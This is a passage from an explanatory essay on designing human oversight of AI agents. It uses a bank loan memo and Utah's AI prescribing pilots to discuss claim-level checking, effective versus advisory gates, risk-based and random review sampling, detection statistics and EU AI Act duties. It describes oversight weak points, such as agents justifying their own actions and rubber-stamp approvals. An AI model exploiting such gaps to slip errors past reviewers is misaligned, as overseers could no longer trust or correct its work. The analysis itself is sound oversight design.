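Suppose the officer reads in a finished memo that the furniture maker has a strong order book, modest cost pressure and enough income to repay $2 million. The memo is fluent and consistent, and the officer has no quick way to check its claims, so approving it mostly shows that the officer read it.

Now suppose the officer sees three claims from the memo next to the passages they came from.

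| Claim in the memo | What the filing contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue fell 8% | Revenue "may have fallen about 8%, unaudited" | The doubt is missing |
| Material costs were $4.6 million | Material costs were $4.0 million | The figure is wrong |
| The company has a three-year hotel contract | A new three-year contract with a hotel chain | The claim matches |

This might take three minutes, and two of the three comparisons reveal a problem without the officer having to redo the analysis. If checking took as long as the original work, the bank would save nothing by using agents, and the officer would be tempted to skip the check. Shi and DiFranzo cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) for the claim that people may accept an AI's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it.

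The writer agent shouldn't choose the three claims. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a system may produce an action along with the explanation and validation used to justify it. The bank could instead have a program always select the figures that most affect the repayment estimate. The officer would still need to look through the filing for important facts missing from the memo.

The officer also needs some knowledge of lending to judge how much an unaudited figure matters, though anyone can see that $4.6 million and $4.0 million differ.

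Finally, the officer's decision has to control what happens next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where the system can record a rejection and still carry on, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops or changes the action. The bank can test this by having an officer reject a dummy application and checking that no loan contract goes out.

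An ineffective checkpoint in the middle of a pipeline can be worse than none. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent links a small change in a program to an unrelated problem, and the programmer approves the link without checking it. A later agent then writes a misleading summary based on that link, and another assigns reviewers with the wrong expertise. Similarly, if the bank's officer approved the summary by habit, the analyst might have less reason to question it, especially if the page carried a label such as "checked by a person".

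### More requests than time

An officer with 80 approval requests in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. With 400 requests, that falls to 72 seconds, barely enough to read the recommendation, and the officer may start approving by habit. Few studies measure how quickly this happens when people review agents' work. Wu and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues showing that software developers rarely monitored coding agents as they worked and mostly reviewed the results afterward.

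The bank could spend its review time in several ways. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications a month, 50 of the recommendations contain a serious error, and its officers have 100 hours for reviews. Suppose also that a six-minute review catches 20% of errors, a 30-minute review catches 80%, and a risk score picks out 200 applications that contain half of the errors.

| Method | Applications reviewed | Time for each | Errors caught |
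|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 10 |
| Risk-based review | 200 | 30 minutes | 20 |
| Random sampling | 200 | 30 minutes | 8 |

Reviewing every application catches fewer errors here than carefully reviewing the riskiest fifth. Full review would catch 40 errors if there were enough officers to spend 30 minutes on each application, but that would take 500 hours.

Risk-based review depends on recognizing risk, and simple rules can help. Utah lets companies test AI in medicine under special agreements. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, an AI that renews prescriptions for the company Legion must send patients to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if a patient asks for human review. The bank could have similar rules for unaudited accounts or a large fall in revenue. A program should apply these rules to the original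 filings, not to the summary.

Random sampling catches the fewest errors in the example, but it gives the bank a fair estimate of the total, including kinds of error that the risk score misses. A sensible compromise would be to review 160 risky applications and 40 random ones each month. Over a year, the 480 random reviews would have about a 98% chance of catching at least one error of a type that affects 1% of applications.

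The bank also needs to know how many errors its officers miss. In an example from Jarmak, 2% of items are defective, so a sample of 100 contains about two defects. Missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests testing a checker on a sample with 40 defective items instead, so that each miss changes the rate by 2.5 points. The bank could do this by adding known errors to old applications and mixing them into the officers' work, as long as it removes them before anyone makes a loan.

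### Utah's schedule for reducing review

A prescribing pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026, shows how review can shrink as a system builds a track record. An AI from Nolla Health prescribes treatment for mild to moderate acne without a doctor's visit, choosing only from preapproved topical treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's schedule.

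| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | The rest | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | – |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. Reviewers who check the same share of cases weekly rather than monthly find no more errors, but they find them sooner, when fewer patients have received a bad prescription.

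To move to the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The company also sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

#### What the early stages can establish

If physicians would disagree with 8% of a system's prescriptions, the system still has about an 18% chance of reaching at least 95% agreement on 100 patients, assuming one prescription each. Automation bias may also inflate the agreement rate, since the physicians review a prescription that the AI has already written. A stricter test would have the physicians choose a treatment for some patients before they see the AI's choice.

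The absence of serious adverse events is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and a 55% chance among the first 600. If n reviews find no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n (the 95% upper confidence bound), which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.5% after 600.

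An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, used larger groups. Healthesystems reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to a pharmacy, the next 1,000 patients' afterward, and then 5% to 10% each month. If the first 250 patients' renewals contained no errors, that would rule out error rates above about 1.2%. A smaller group may be reasonable for acne creams, which carry less risk than many drugs, but not for birth control, which Nolla Health is considering. Jarmak argues that evidence from one kind of action shouldn't count toward giving an AI more authority over another.

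#### What a sample can detect

The chance that a random sample of n cases includes at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate. If the third stage handles 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain about 25 prescriptions after one week, 100 after one month, and 900 after nine months.

| Error rate | 25 reviewed | 100 reviewed | 900 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 72% | 99% | Almost 100% |
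| 1 in 100 | 22% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 59% |

A monthly sample would therefore reveal a common error quickly but would usually miss an error that affects one patient in 1,000. These figures assume that the physician recognizes every error in the sample. If physicians noticed only 65% of errors, the chance of finding a 1-in-100 error in a month would drop from 63% to 48%. At 30%, it would be 26%. (These are the success rates from the workflow experiment, so they are only an illustration for physicians.)

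Sampling also does little for individual patients. If ten of the 1,000 prescriptions were wrong, the sample would include one of them on average, and the other nine would go unreviewed unless they led to a side effect or an escalation. Even the patient whose wrong prescription was sampled would already have it. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, which a physician can tell the patient to stop using. The bank can't easily take back a $2 million loan, so it should sample before it signs.

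A bank that copied the schedule should also decide in advance when to bring back full review. It could return to full review after two serious errors in a single monthly sample, or when any of the four agents gets a new model, because the old model's record may no longer apply.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

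The general duties don't set a review rate or a sample size. A bank could have an officer approve every memo and still fail to meet them if the officer had no practical way to understand or override the recommendation.

The Act treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. A system that assesses a company such as the furniture maker for a loan would probably not be high-risk, but one that assesses its owner for a personal loan would be.

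The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 14 was originally due to apply to credit assessments on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2, 2027 at the latest. If the postponement took effect in time, Article 14 does not yet bind these systems in December 2026. Otherwise, it has applied since August, so a lender needs to confirm which date governs its system.
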